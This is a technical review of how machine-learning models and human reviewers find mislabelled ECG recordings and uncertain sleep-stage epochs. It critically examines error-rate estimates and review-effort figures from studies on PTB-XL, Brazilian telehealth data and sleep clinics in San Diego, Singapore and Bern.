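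Doggart and colleagues did not report how many of the 158 were marked as human-validated in PTB-XL, so it is unclear whether the errors came mainly from unchecked machine reports or also from reports a cardiologist had reviewed.

PTB-XL itself does not seem to include the corrected rhythm labels. According to the release notes by Wagner and colleagues, the current version, 1.0.3, differs from the original only in corrected record numbers, the removal of 38 duplicate recordings and merged labels for the copies that remain. The collection's page lists 1,593 publications that cite it.

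### An earlier model flagged more and found less

A conference abstract by Doggart and Kennedy, also titled *Automated Identification of Label Errors in Large Electrocardiogram Datasets*, describes the same project with a weaker network. They used the same method but trained on 34,703 ECGs, about a tenth as many, and on six rhythms, without the pacemaker class.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
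| ECGs in the training archive | 34,703 | 368,202 |
| PTB-XL records flagged | 767 (3.51%) | 515 (2.36%) |
| Records reviewed | top 100 | top 200 |
| Wrong or missing label | 61 (61%) | 158 (79%) |

PTB-XL's labels did not change between the two attempts, so the number of flagged records fell from 767 to 515 because of the model and the method. That number is a poor measure of how many labels are wrong, because a weak model flags more correct labels by mistake.

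The two hit rates are not quite comparable, because the reviewers seem to have counted different things. Of the 61 errors reported in the abstract, 25 were ECGs too noisy to read, 17 were flutters labelled as fibrillation and 6 were sinus rhythm with extra beats labelled as fibrillation. The later paper has no category for unreadable ECGs. Without the 25 noisy recordings, 36 of the earlier model's top 100 ECGs had the wrong rhythm label. Measured from 36% instead of 61%, the improvement to 74% or 79% is larger, although some of it may come from the new pacemaker class rather than the extra training data.

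### The 1.86% error rate

Doggart and colleagues estimate that 1.86% of PTB-XL's rhythm labels are wrong. Reviewers confirmed errors in 158 of the 200 flagged ECGs they checked, or 79%. Applying that rate to all 515 flagged ECGs gives about 407 errors in the collection of 21,837. The confirmed errors alone make up 0.72% of the collection. More than half of the estimate is extrapolation, and it depends on two assumptions that have opposite effects on the result.

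One assumption is that the 315 flagged ECGs nobody reviewed are as likely to be mislabeled as the 200 at the top of the list. This is unlikely because the list was ranked from most to least suspicious. The error rate would be 0.72% if none of the 315 were mislabeled, about 1.4% if half were, and 2.17% if all were.

The estimate also includes no errors from the 21,322 ECGs that confident learning did not flag. If 1% of these had a wrong rhythm label, there would be 213 more errors, more than the reviewers confirmed in total. The team did not audit a sample of the unflagged ECGs.

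Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, show how wrong this assumption can be. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against US tobacco companies, with labels such as "letter", "memo" and "invoice". Larson and Leach compared confident learning with a review of all 400,000 documents. The method estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of labels were wrong, while the review found about 10.5%. With default settings, confident learning identified fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels.

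The shortfall may be smaller for heart rhythms. RVL-CDIP's original release had no written definitions of its categories, and a letter is harder to tell from a memo than sinus rhythm is from fibrillation. The comparison still suggests treating 1.86% as a rough figure for the errors this model could find.

The rhythm labels are also probably among the more reliable in PTB-XL. Doggart and colleagues expected a higher error rate for subtler abnormalities, and the collection's duplicates provide a small test. The change log in PhysioNet's *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.3* lists 36 groups of identical recordings that had entered the collection as separate records with separate labels. In 16 groups, the copies' labels differed on possible infarcts, signs of poor blood supply, enlarged chambers or extra beats. The basic rhythm was the same in 15 of these groups,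 and in the remaining one no copy had a rhythm label.

None of the 16 groups included fibrillation or flutter, so they don't test the distinction that caused most of the errors in the audit. But they show that two readings of an identical signal often produced different diagnoses in this collection, so a model used to audit those diagnoses would flag many ambiguous cases as well as errors.

### Ranking clear errors ahead of ambiguous records

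When a list is too long for experts to review in full, clear label errors should come first, because they take fewer readings to settle than ambiguous records. Ranking by the model's uncertainty alone puts the ambiguous records first.

Bernhardt and colleagues call their ranking method active label cleaning. It scores each record by taking the cross-entropy between the stored label and the model's probabilities, then subtracting the entropy of those probabilities. Cross-entropy measures how badly the stored label fits the probabilities. For a record with one stored label, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over several labels and close to zero when it puts almost all of it on one.

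score = −ln(probability of the stored label) − entropy

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), with one term for each possible label

The four records below have three possible labels each. The last one is the fibrillation record from the explanation of confident learning.

| Record | Probability of stored label | Other probabilities | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear label error | 0.02 | 0.97, 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.15 | 3.76 |
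| Wrong label, unclear replacement | 0.02 | 0.49, 0.49 | 3.91 | 0.78 | 3.13 |
| Ambiguous | 0.35 | 0.40, 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.08 | −0.03 |
| Labelled fibrillation, probably flutter | 0.25 | 0.70, 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The clear error scores about 3.8 and the ambiguous record about 0. Ranking by entropy alone would put the ambiguous record first, at 1.08, and the clear error last, at 0.15. The clear error's stored label is suspicious because the model assigns very high probability to a different label.

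Ranking by self-confidence, as Doggart and colleagues did, would also put the clear error ahead of the ambiguous record. But the first two rows would tie, because the stored label has a probability of 0.02 in both. Subtracting the entropy moves the second row down, since two readers may well disagree about which label should replace the stored one.

The entropy term matters less when there are only two possible labels, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. The score and self-confidence rank records in the same order when the stored label's probability is below about 0.78. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the term made little difference on chest X-rays with two labels and left it out of that simulation.

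In this procedure, annotators re-label the top-ranked record one at a time until one label has more votes than any other, counting the stored label as a vote. For a clear error, the first new reading produces a tie and the second breaks it. An ambiguous record may need many more readings, so the ranking moves it down. The model can learn from the corrected labels before it ranks the remaining records again.

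Bernhardt and colleagues measured the gain in simulations that drew annotators' answers at random from the recorded distribution of opinions. One set contained 26,684 chest X-rays, about 13% of them mislabelled. The other contained everyday photographs, 15% of them mislabelled. Each photograph had been labelled by about 51 people in an earlier project. Raising the share of correct labels to 90% took about a third as many new readings as random selection on the X-rays, and 40% as many on the photographs. The fourfold gain was the best result under realistic conditions.

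The gain over random selection can be much larger when errors are rare. If 1.86% of PTB-XL's rhythm labels were wrong, a random selection of 200 ECGs would contain about four errors. Doggart and colleagues found 158 in the 200 at the top of their list. Even if the true error rate were several times higher, a random selection would have contained far fewer errors.

Bernhardt and colleagues also tried ranking the photographs by how much the predictions changed between versions of one model, which is similar to the ranking in the 2017 Challenge. After relabelling, models trained on the two sets of labels were about equally accurate, at 68.3% and 68.4%. But relabelling by disagreement corrected significantly fewer labels, because the ranking favoured images near the boundary between two classes, and many of those already had the right label.

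The type of error also affects how well the ranking works. In another simulation, 40% of the labels were wrong, and the annotators corrected the top 10% of the list. When errors fell on images at random, 97.5% of the selected images had a wrong label, compared with 86.8% when errors fell mainly on images that look like another class. Errors in ECG archives probably resemble the second pattern, since readers confuse flutter with fibrillation far more often than with a pacemaker rhythm. The simulated annotators never saw the stored label, so the results don't include any effect of anchoring.

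### Brazilian ECG reports compared with an older program

Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, needed labels for a much larger collection. The Telehealth Network of Minas Gerais, a public service in Brazil, receives ECGs from clinics in 811 towns and districts, and one of its cardiologists writes a report on each. The team used 2,322,513 ECGs from 2010 to 2016 to train and tune a neural network that recognises six abnormalities:

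- first-degree atrioventricular block, in which the PR interval is long;
- right bundle branch block and left bundle branch block, in which the signal travels slowly through one side of the heart and the QRS complex becomes wide;
- sinus bradycardia and sinus tachycardia, in which the heart has a normal rhythm but beats unusually slowly or fast;
- atrial fibrillation.

The cardiologists had written their reports as free text, so the team first used software to convert them into labels. To test the software, a cardiologist labelled 4,557 reports by hand. The software's F1 was above 0.97 for the three rhythms, about 0.84 for the two bundle branch blocks and 0.73 for first-degree block. A label could therefore reflect the software's misreading of a report rather than the cardiologist's diagnosis.

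The team then compared each label with two automatic readings of the same ECG. Both came from a University of Glasgow program that measures the waves and applies rules to reach a diagnosis. One reading was the program's diagnostic statement and the other was its Minnesota code, a standard classification for research on large populations. Agreement between the two readings is weaker evidence than agreement between two cardiologists, because an error in measuring a wave can affect both readings.

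The team first accepted any abnormality that appeared in both the cardiologist's report and at least one automatic reading, and rejected any that appeared only in a single automatic reading. These rules did not settle abnormalities that appeared in both automatic readings but not in the report, or only in the report.

The next rules used the program's measurements to reject some of the remaining diagnoses. A heart rate below 100 beats a minute, for example, ruled out sinus tachycardia, which removed 8,376 diagnoses by cardiologists and 2 by the program. A heart rate above 50 ruled out sinus bradycardia, which removed 7,361 diagnoses by cardiologists and 16,427 by the program. So many rejections suggest that the cardiologists and the program used different cut-offs for a slow heartbeat. Many of the rejected diagnoses may have been defensible under a different definition.

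The team then reviewed 100 ECGs by hand for each abnormality to see when they could trust the cardiologist's report alone. Based on the results, they accepted most of the remaining diagnoses that appeared only in the report.

| Abnormality | Measurement that ruled it out | Accepted on the report alone | Final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree block | PR interval under 190 ms | 13,645 | 35,759 |
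| Right bundle branch block | QRS under 115 ms | 26,033 | 63,528 |
| Left bundle branch block | QRS under 115 ms | none | 39,842 |
| Sinus bradycardia | Heart rate above 50 | 12,200 | 37,949 |
| Sinus tachycardia | Heart rate below 100 | 14,604 | 49,872 |
| Atrial fibrillation | none | 14,604, if the heartbeat was irregular enough | 41,862 |

The paper lists 14,604 for both sinus tachycardia and fibrillation, and one is probably a copying error. Even so, for every abnormality except left bundle branch block, roughly 30% to 40% of the final labels seem to depend on one cardiologist's report, with no support from either automatic reading.

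Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that these rules introduced false positives in less than 3% of all exams. If "all exams" means the whole collection, that is fewer than about 70,000 ECGs. The rules accepted only about 81,000 diagnoses based on the report alone, so most of them could be wrong and the estimate would still hold. The true number of false positives is probably much lower, but the published estimate doesn't establish that.

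### The conflicts that went to manual review

After all the rules, 34,512 ECGs remained, or 1.5% of the collection. They fell into three groups:

- both automatic readings contained an abnormality that the report did not, and no measurement had ruled it out;
- only the report contained left bundle branch block;
- only the report contained fibrillation, and the heartbeat was too regular for the rule to accept it.

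Medical students spent several months reviewing these ECGs under an experienced cardiologist's supervision. Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed with the cardiologist's report or with the program, so the review provides no estimate of either's error rate.

The rules could also miss errors. If the cardiologist missed an abnormality and only one automatic reading contained it, the team rejected the finding without anyone looking at the ECG again. If the cardiologist and both automatic readings missed it, the readings did not conflict, so the rules could not detect the error.

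For *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals*, Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on images of ECGs from the same telehealth network and tested it on Brazilian ECGs it had not seen and on PTB-XL. For each of the six abnormalities in each test set, two cardiologists re-read the ten ECGs where the model was most confident of the abnormality but the stored label did not include it. They concluded that the stored label was wrong in all 120 cases.

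This confirms that strong disagreement between a good model and a stored label usually points to an error, this time with a different network and different reviewers from those in Belfast. It is weak evidence of how common such errors are, because the 120 were the most extreme cases among hundreds of thousands of labels.

### A test set with its own labels

Ribeiro and colleagues scored their network on a separate set of 827 ECGs from other patients, recorded between April and September 2018, rather than on the reconciled labels. Two cardiologists labelled these ECGs independently, choosing from a fixed list of abnormalities, so no software had to interpret free text. Where they disagreed, a third, senior specialist decided after seeing both labels.

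Cohen's kappa between the two cardiologists was 0.96 for both left and right bundle branch block, 0.90 for sinus tachycardia, 0.84 for sinus bradycardia, 0.83 for fibrillation and 0.74 for first-degree block. Kappa for the Challenge's panel was much lower, at 0.245, but that panel read only difficult ECGs, while most of the Brazilian test ECGs had none of the six abnormalities.

The test labels are not completely independent of the Glasgow program, because the cardiologists could see its measurements on their screens. If the program measured a PR interval incorrectly, both cardiologists may have relied on the same wrong number. Seeing the measurements could have made them agree more often, as well as read the ECGs more accurately.

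The test set also has few examples of rare abnormalities. Only 13 of its ECGs show fibrillation, and the network found 10 of them, a sensitivity of 77%. Finding one more would have raised this to 85%, so a single disputed label can noticeably change the result. The network's F1 was between 0.87 and 1.00 for the six abnormalities, at least as high as that of the medical residents and students who read the same ECGs, but for most abnormalities the difference was not statistically significant.

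Sangha and colleagues' network had an average F1 of 0.74 on Brazilian ECGs with labels from routine care and 0.89 on the 827 ECGs that the cardiologists had labelled separately. Wrong labels in the routine data probably account for part of the gap, since a network loses points for finding a real abnormality that the label lacks. But most of the abnormalities are also more common among the 827 ECGs, which by itself raises F1 because a larger share of the network's alarms are right.

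The telehealth network's newer collection, *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2025), starts from more consistent labels. Its 2,735,269 ECGs are labelled using 66 diagnostic classes that have standard criteria and that the network's cardiologists use in their everyday work. Several cardiologists reviewed the labels in a separate test set of 8,475 ECGs, which is about ten times the size of the earlier test set.

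## Uncertain sleep epochs sent to a technician: the San Diego study

The ECG audits looked for conflicts between stored labels and a model's output. A new sleep recording has no stored labels, so if software stages it, the epochs to re-read have to be chosen by how the software divides probability among the sleep stages. Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021) tried this at the University of California, San Diego, in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, with a real technician re-reading the flagged epochs.

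The study's abstract reports an average improvement of 0.28 in Cohen's kappa and a 60% reduction in scoring time. The 0.28 is the gain from copying the reference labels into every flagged epoch. With the technician's own readings, average kappa did not rise.

### A stager with one EEG channel

Kang and colleagues recorded 40 people for one night each with full polysomnography. Fifteen were healthy and 25 had obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the upper airway repeatedly narrows or closes, disrupting sleep. The team trained its stager on 20 people, five healthy and five each with mild, moderate and severe apnoea. It then tested the stager on the other 20, of whom ten were healthy, three had mild apnoea, three moderate and four severe.

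The stager, which the group had introduced in *A State Space and Density Estimation Framework for Sleep Staging*, uses a single EEG channel from the left front of the scalp. Human scorers also look at eye movements and muscle tone, which help them recognise stage R.

For each epoch, the program measures the strength of the brain's rhythms at different frequencies. It has learned from the training nights how these measurements are distributed in each sleep stage, so it can calculate how likely an epoch's measurements would be if the sleeper were in N2, N3 or another stage. A hidden Markov model then treats the sleep stage as an unseen state that changes from one epoch to the next with known probabilities. It combines the evidence from each epoch with the evidence from the epochs before and after to calculate the probability of each stage. The team also trained a small neural network on the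 same nights, but the published entropy figures for each stage come from the Markov model.

The stager's accuracy was modest. It matched the reference standard, a manual scoring of the full polysomnography, on 11,645 of 17,426 epochs (67%). Kang and colleagues write that they wanted to show that an imperfect classifier becomes more useful when it reports its uncertainty, not to build an accurate one.

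### Shannon entropy and the 1-bit threshold

The team measured uncertainty with Shannon entropy, the quantity that active label cleaning subtracts in its ranking score. Here the logarithms have base 2, so the unit is the bit:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₅ log₂ p₅)

Entropy is 0 when one stage has all the probability and 2.32 bits when each of the five stages has 0.2. Kang and colleagues set the threshold at 1 bit, which is the entropy when two stages each have a probability of 0.5. The program flagged every epoch with entropy above that threshold.

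Suppose an epoch has probabilities of 0.80 for N2, 0.15 for N3 and 0.05 for N1. Its entropy is 0.26 + 0.41 + 0.22 = 0.88 bits, so the program's label is kept. An epoch with probabilities of 0.55 for N2, 0.40 for N1 and 0.05 for W has an entropy of 0.47 + 0.53 + 0.22 = 1.22 bits, so the technician would re-read it.

Two further cases show where the rule departs from intuition.

| Class probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Flagged |
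|---|---|---|
| N2 0.80, N3 0.15, N1 0.05 | 0.88 | No |
| W 0.52, N1 0.48 | 0.999 | No |
| N2 0.55, N1 0.40, W 0.05 | 1.22 | Yes |
| N2 0.70, N1 0.10, N3 0.10, W 0.05, R 0.05 | 1.46 | Yes |

An epoch split almost evenly between waking and N1 stays just under the 1-bit threshold, because the entropy of two stages cannot exceed 1 bit. In practice, a near-tie usually leaves a little probability for a third stage, which is enough to push the entropy above 1 bit. An epoch with one stage at 0.70 goes to the technician because the remaining probability is spread across the other stages.

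Epochs whose labels matched the reference had a mean entropy of 0.63 bits and those that did not had 1.07, but the two groups overlapped a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each. Since the mean for errors was barely above the threshold, a large share of errors must have fallen below it. For N1 the relationship was reversed, with correct epochs averaging 1.32 bits and incorrect ones 1.11. The rule therefore sent many correct N1 labels for review and let many wrong ones through.

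### What the technician saw

It is unclear whether the review was blinded, because Kang and colleagues describe it in three ways. Their description of the data says that the registered technician who re-read the flagged epochs was "blinded to the initial manual or automated scoring". Their description of the workflow says that the technician looked at each flagged epoch and its surroundings with all the polysomnography channels, then either agreed with the algorithm's estimate or changed it to one of the other four stages. The technician would have had to see the estimate to knowingly agree with it. In the discussion, they write that flagged epochs appeared without any label, while the epochs that the program had not flagged kept theirs.

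The third description probably reconciles the other two. If so, the technician chose a stage for an unlabelled epoch, and "agree" or "change" describes how that choice compared with the program's label afterwards.

Even so, the technician was only partly blinded. The technician knew that the program was uncertain about every blank epoch, and could see its labels on the neighbouring epochs. Scoring rules often carry a stage forward from one epoch to the next, so a wrong neighbouring label could have influenced the reading. Kang and colleagues call for more research on how knowing an algorithm's decision affects a clinician's decision.

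### The same nights scored four ways

The team compared four versions of each test night with the reference standard. The first was the program's output alone. The second used the technician's readings in all flagged epochs, and the third used them only in flagged epochs that the team considered clinically relevant. The fourth used the reference label in every flagged epoch, to find the most that review could achieve. The averages below come from the published table, which gives kappa for each person.

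| Group | Nights | Share flagged | Program alone | Technician's review | Relevant epochs only | Reference labels substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 25% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Mild apnoea | 3 | 48% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Moderate apnoea | 3 | 54% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Severe apnoea | 4 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| All | 20 | 40% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

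The 0.28 in the abstract is the difference between 0.55 and 0.83. The technician's review lowered the average from 0.546 to 0.541. Kappa rose on 11 nights, fell on seven and stayed the same on two. It rose by 0.06 to 0.11 on all three nights with mild apnoea and did not rise on any of the four with severe apnoea.

One night accounts for much of the poor result. Subject 9, whose breathing stopped or weakened 60 times an hour, had 81% of the night flagged, and kappa fell from 0.55 to 0.15 after review. Two trained scorers rarely differ that much, even on badly broken sleep, so a technical fault such as misaligned epochs is possible. Kang and colleagues don't discuss the case. Without subject 9, review would have raised the average from 0.546 to 0.561, still a very small gain for about 27 minutes of a technician's time per night.

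All four versions have the same program labels in unflagged epochs, so they differ only in the flagged ones. Since the average hardly changed, the technician must have disagreed with the reference in those epochs about as often as the program had. This is more surprising because the technician could see eye movements, muscle tone and breathing, which the program did not have.

### What perfect correction measures

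Kang and colleagues correctly present substitution as a theoretical maximum, but it is a poor guide to how well entropy identifies errors, because replacing the labels of any epochs with reference labels raises agreement with the reference. On subject 9's night, 81% of the final labels came from the reference, and kappa reached 0.95.

A fairer test is to compare this result with replacing the labels of the same number of epochs chosen at random. Replacing the labels of a random 40% of epochs would remove about 40% of the disagreements. Applying this to each night's flagged share, and assuming that chance agreement stays about the same, gives an average kappa of roughly 0.74. So random selection would have produced about 0.19 of the 0.28 gain in kappa, and choosing epochs by entropy added the remaining 0.09.

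The contribution also varied greatly from person to person. On subject 19's night, replacing 18% of epochs removed 70% of the disagreement, so the program's uncertainty was concentrated where its errors were. On subject 17's night, replacing 22% of epochs removed only 25% of the disagreement, hardly better than choosing epochs at random, and the rest was in epochs that no one would have re-read. Both people were healthy.

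Among unflagged epochs, the program matched the reference 90% of the time for N2 and 87% for W, but only 65% for N3 and 60% for N1. Nearly all the N3 mismatches were confusions with N2. The program's scoring of deep sleep (N3) could therefore be considerably wrong even on a night when it flagged very little, and a technician who trusted the unflagged labels would miss the errors.

### The "clinically relevant" epochs

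When the technician's review failed to raise agreement as expected, the team limited it to epochs that were both uncertain and clinically relevant. Average kappa rose to 0.64, a gain of 0.09 over the program alone. Kappa improved on nineteen nights and stayed the same on one. Subject 9's kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.70.

The selection of epochs probably depended on the reference labels. Kang and colleagues explain relevance with an example in which "the truth was between stage REM vs. N3", as opposed to W and N1, which even experts find hard to tell apart. Throughout the article, "ground truth" means the manual scoring of the full polysomnography. But they also write of epochs "uncertain between clinically relevant stages", which could mean the two stages with the highest class probabilities. A clinic could apply a rule based on the probabilities, but a rule based on the reference would require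 it to score the night by hand before deciding which epochs to review.

Using the reference to select epochs would also bias the result. If the program's label for an epoch is already known to be wrong, a technician's change can correct it or leave it wrong, but cannot turn a match into a mismatch. The more of these epochs a rule keeps, and the more correctly labelled ones it discards, the less harm a review can do. None of the 20 nights got worse, compared with seven in the unrestricted review, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

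Kang and colleagues don't list the pairs of stages they counted as relevant. Rusanen, Jouan and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, read the result as an improvement only for R versus N3. That seems too narrow, since confusion between those two stages accounts for at most 5% of flagged epochs in either stage. Other pairs must have been included to produce a gain of 0.09. Kang and colleagues report only one review time per night, so the restricted version was probably a second analysis of the same readings.

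### Ambiguous epochs or a different reader

Kang and colleagues conclude that human scorers are uncertain about the same epochs as the program, especially between waking and N1, so a technician's reading is no more likely than the program's to match the reference. Scorers do disagree most about N1, and a program trained on human scoring tends to spread its probabilities across sleep stages where the signal is mixed.

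Rusanen and colleagues tested a related idea with another sleep-staging program and ten scorers per recording. They applied the same cut-off to the program and the scorers, and the program flagged 54% to 61% of the epochs on which the scorers were most divided. But it flagged about 10% of a typical recording, compared with 2.4% for the scorers, so most of the epochs it flagged were not among the most disputed.

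Kang's study cannot distinguish ambiguous epochs from a difference in habit between two readers, because one technician did the reviewing and a single scoring of each night served as the truth. If the technician tended to call N1 where the reference scorer called W, each such reading would count as an error, although a third scorer might have agreed with the technician. For the same reason, the kappa of 0.54 after review shows only that the reviewed labels were no closer to this reference than the program's, not that they were no better.

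*Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* (Choo, Mok and colleagues, 2023), a study from Singapore, compared software staging before and after expert review with manual scoring from the hospital and from a scorer at an outside company. The software, made by Neurobit, which employs some of the co-authors, staged 86 patients' nights. Technologists at the hospital reviewed all of the software's output and changed 11.6% of epochs. After review, average kappa with the hospital's manual scoring rose from 0.695 to 0.740, while average kappa with the outside scorer fell from 0.680 to 0.671. Technologists seldom reviewed nights they had scored themselves, and at least six months separated the two tasks, so memory is unlikely to explain the rise.

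In epochs where the hospital and the outside scorer had given the same label, the software already matched them 89.4% of the time, and review raised this only to 89.8%. The technologists mostly changed epochs on which readers differ, moving them towards their own laboratory's practice. Nearly half the changes were from N2 to N1, from W to N1 or from N2 to N3. Review improved agreement with the hospital's own scoring but slightly reduced agreement with the outside scorer.

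San Diego's result looks like the comparison with an outside scorer, on a larger scale. The study needed several technicians to score the flagged epochs independently, and a panel against which to score both the program and the reviewed labels. If the panel had split on the epochs where the technician and the reference differed, ambiguity would be the better explanation, but if it had mostly agreed with one of them, the other's labels were wrong.

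### How much of the night, and how many minutes

The program flagged between 18% and 38% of the night for the ten healthy people, less than for anyone else in the study. A fixed threshold thus gives technicians the least work on the easiest recordings, which is sensible. But for the ten people with apnoea, it flagged between 39% and 81% of the night, 55% on average, and such patients make up much of a sleep clinic's caseload.

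The number of flagged epochs is less certain than the share. In the published table, the column headed as epochs targeted for review adds up to 5,781, which is exactly the number of epochs the program got wrong according to another part of the article. The counts also fit badly with the percentages beside them. If 389 epochs were 22% of subject 17's night, the recording would have lasted nearly 15 hours. The column may list errors under the wrong heading. The percentages agree better with the substitution results, in which nights with a larger share flagged gained more.

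Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold would need to change with the task, the data and the model's training. *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight*, which builds on the stager that Rusanen and colleagues tested, describes one such change. After a trial on 50 recordings, its developers changed the threshold on a sleep technologist's advice because it had marked too much of the night as uncertain. A threshold chosen this way depends on how much the reviewer is willing to check as well as on the model's errors, and any epoch not marked as uncertain keeps the model's label.

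The technician spent 15 to 40 minutes on each night, 27 on average. Kang and colleagues do not report a time for scoring the same nights in full, so the 60% time saving has no published baseline. If 27 minutes is 40% of the full time, full scoring would take about 68 minutes, which is plausible. But the program also left an average of 60% of the night unflagged, and the team may have inferred the time saving from that.

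The second method would overstate the benefit on easy nights, because review time did not fall in proportion to the share of epochs flagged. Reviewing a quarter of the epochs took 22 minutes for healthy people's nights, while reviewing 60% took 32 minutes for nights with severe apnoea. Isolated epochs take longer to judge than consecutive ones because the reader has to look at what comes before and after each one.

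In the Singapore study, manual scoring took 70.7 minutes per night, and checking the software's complete output took 32.1 minutes, including breathing events, which the San Diego technician did not score. Reviewing only the uncertain epochs from San Diego's weaker sleep-staging software took nearly as long as that complete check, though the two times are not strictly comparable because the patients, software and laboratories differed.

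### Choosing epochs by their consequences

Kang and colleagues suggest that how much review a night needs depends on the clinical question. Diagnosing apnoea may require only a reliable distinction between sleep and waking, while diagnosing narcolepsy depends on when sleep and stage R begin. Choo and colleagues apply the same idea in a rule that needs no reference labels. They recommend a quick look at the first epochs of sleep and of R, because a single wrong epoch there can shift the time to sleep onset or to R by many minutes. In their data, review raised agreement on the time to R from 0.863 to 0.963 (1 is perfect), even though it improved staging only slightly overall. They expect this check, combined with a closer look at breathing events and arousals, to take about 15 minutes, but they had not timed it.

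Kang and colleagues also raise the possibility of doing without the technician, for example by giving each uncertain epoch its second most likely stage. This would probably reduce accuracy. If the class probabilities are well calibrated, the most likely stage is right more often than the second most likely, and 70% of flagged epochs in N2 already matched the reference.

Their other suggestion is to train a separate model to re-score uncertain epochs. *LLM-Assisted Label Noise Correction for EEG-Based Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) comes close to this with a language model, which receives a written summary of the epoch's brain rhythms and the stages of its neighbours. The classifier's confidence was below 0.5 for 22,689 of 761,414 training epochs, about 3%. The language model flagged 46% of these as suspicious, and the researchers removed those from the training data instead of re-scoring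 them. The prompt also includes the classifier's label and confidence and gives low confidence as the reason for the review, so the language model is less blinded than the technician in San Diego.

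## Sleep staging with simulated reviewers

In the San Diego study, one technician re-read parts of 20 nights, taking 27 minutes per night. At that rate, reviewing the 4,361 test nights in the largest study of this kind would take almost 2,000 hours. Most researchers studying how much review a sleep-staging program needs therefore simulate the reviewer. They take nights that physicians have already scored, select the epochs where the program's predictions are least certain, and either replace the program's labels with the physicians' or exclude those epochs from the calculation.

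### A second network that predicts errors

Bechny, Monachino and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice*, used 8,832 overnight sleep recordings made at the university hospital in Bern between 2000 and 2021. The patients were aged 0 to 91, and most had a suspected sleep disorder. The team staged the nights with U-Sleep, a neural network that takes one EEG channel and one eye-movement channel and calculates a probability for each of the five sleep stages in every epoch. If a recording has several such pairs, U-Sleep averages the results. The team trained it on 19,578 nights from 13 public databases, then continued training it on 4,245 of the Bern nights.

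The team tested the method on three sets of nights from Bern. The first, which they call in-domain, contains 423 nights scored by the same pool of more than 50 physicians as the training nights. The other two, which they call out-of-domain, contain 1,966 and 1,972 nights, each set scored by a single senior physician who had scored none of the training nights. All three sets come from the same hospital as the training nights, so the out-of-domain sets test whether the method works for a new scorer rather than in a new clinic. Kappa between U-Sleep and the physicians was 0.75 on the first set and 0.78 and 0.73 on the other two, about as high as between two human scorers.

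The simplest sign that a prediction is uncertain is a low maximum probability. This sign is missing when an overconfident network gives 0.95 to a wrong stage, so Bechny and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network to predict the "true class probability", the probability that U-Sleep gave to the stage the physician chose.

| U-Sleep's probabilities | Physician's label | Maximum probability | True class probability |
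|---|---|---|---|
| N2 0.95, N1 0.03, W 0.02 | N2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| N2 0.95, N1 0.03, W 0.02 | N1 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| N2 0.55, N1 0.40, W 0.05 | N1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The maximum probability is the same in the first two rows, although U-Sleep is right in one and wrong in the other. The true class probability separates them. If it is above 0.5, U-Sleep's label must match the physician's, because no other stage can have a higher probability. If it is below 0.2, the label must be wrong, because with five stages the highest probability is always at least 0.2.

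On a new night nobody knows the physician's label, so the second network has to estimate this number. For each epoch it receives U-Sleep's five probabilities, the stage U-Sleep chose, and five values from the layer just before U-Sleep's output. It also uses the epochs before and after.

Bechny and colleagues compared the two measures by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a measure assigns higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen epoch that U-Sleep got wrong than to a randomly chosen epoch that it got right. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect measure gives 100%.

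| Test nights | Maximum probability | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Same physicians as in training | 76.5% | 85.7% |
| First new physician | 82.4% | 85.6% |
| Second new physician | 81.1% | 82.5% |

The second network uses more information than the maximum probability. It can use the neighbouring epochs, and it has learned, from thousands of nights, where U-Sleep and the physicians disagree. It also learned to give low confidence to epochs that physicians had marked "unknown", often because an electrode gave a flat signal. U-Sleep has to assign a stage even to those epochs.

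Its advantage shrank from 9.2 points with familiar physicians to 3.2 and 1.4 points with new ones, so some of what it learned was probably specific to the scorers in the training data. The last two rows are the better guide for a clinic whose physicians had no part in the training. In those rows, the maximum probability did nearly as well, and it needs no extra training.

### How much review a kappa of 0.90 takes

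To simulate review, the team set a threshold for the second network's estimate and treated every epoch below it as reviewed. In those epochs, they replaced U-Sleep's label with the physician's wherever the two differed. They then recalculated the agreement, raised the threshold by 0.01 and repeated this. The resulting effort curve shows the agreement reached for each share of epochs reviewed.

| Target kappa | Same physicians as in training | First new physician | Second new physician |
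|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.6% | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.85 | 15.7% | 9.1% | 17.3% |
| 0.90 | 25.6% | 18.8% | 29.0% |
| 0.95 | 41.5% | 32.9% | 44.0% |

Reaching a kappa of 0.90 thus required reviewing 19% to 29% of epochs, or roughly 180 to 280 in an eight-hour night. These are averages over each test set, and the share for a single patient could be much higher or lower.

Going from 0.75 to 0.90 on the first set means removing about 60% of the disagreements, if chance agreement stays the same. With randomly chosen epochs, reviewers would have to check about 60% of the night to do this, so the second network cut the work by more than half.

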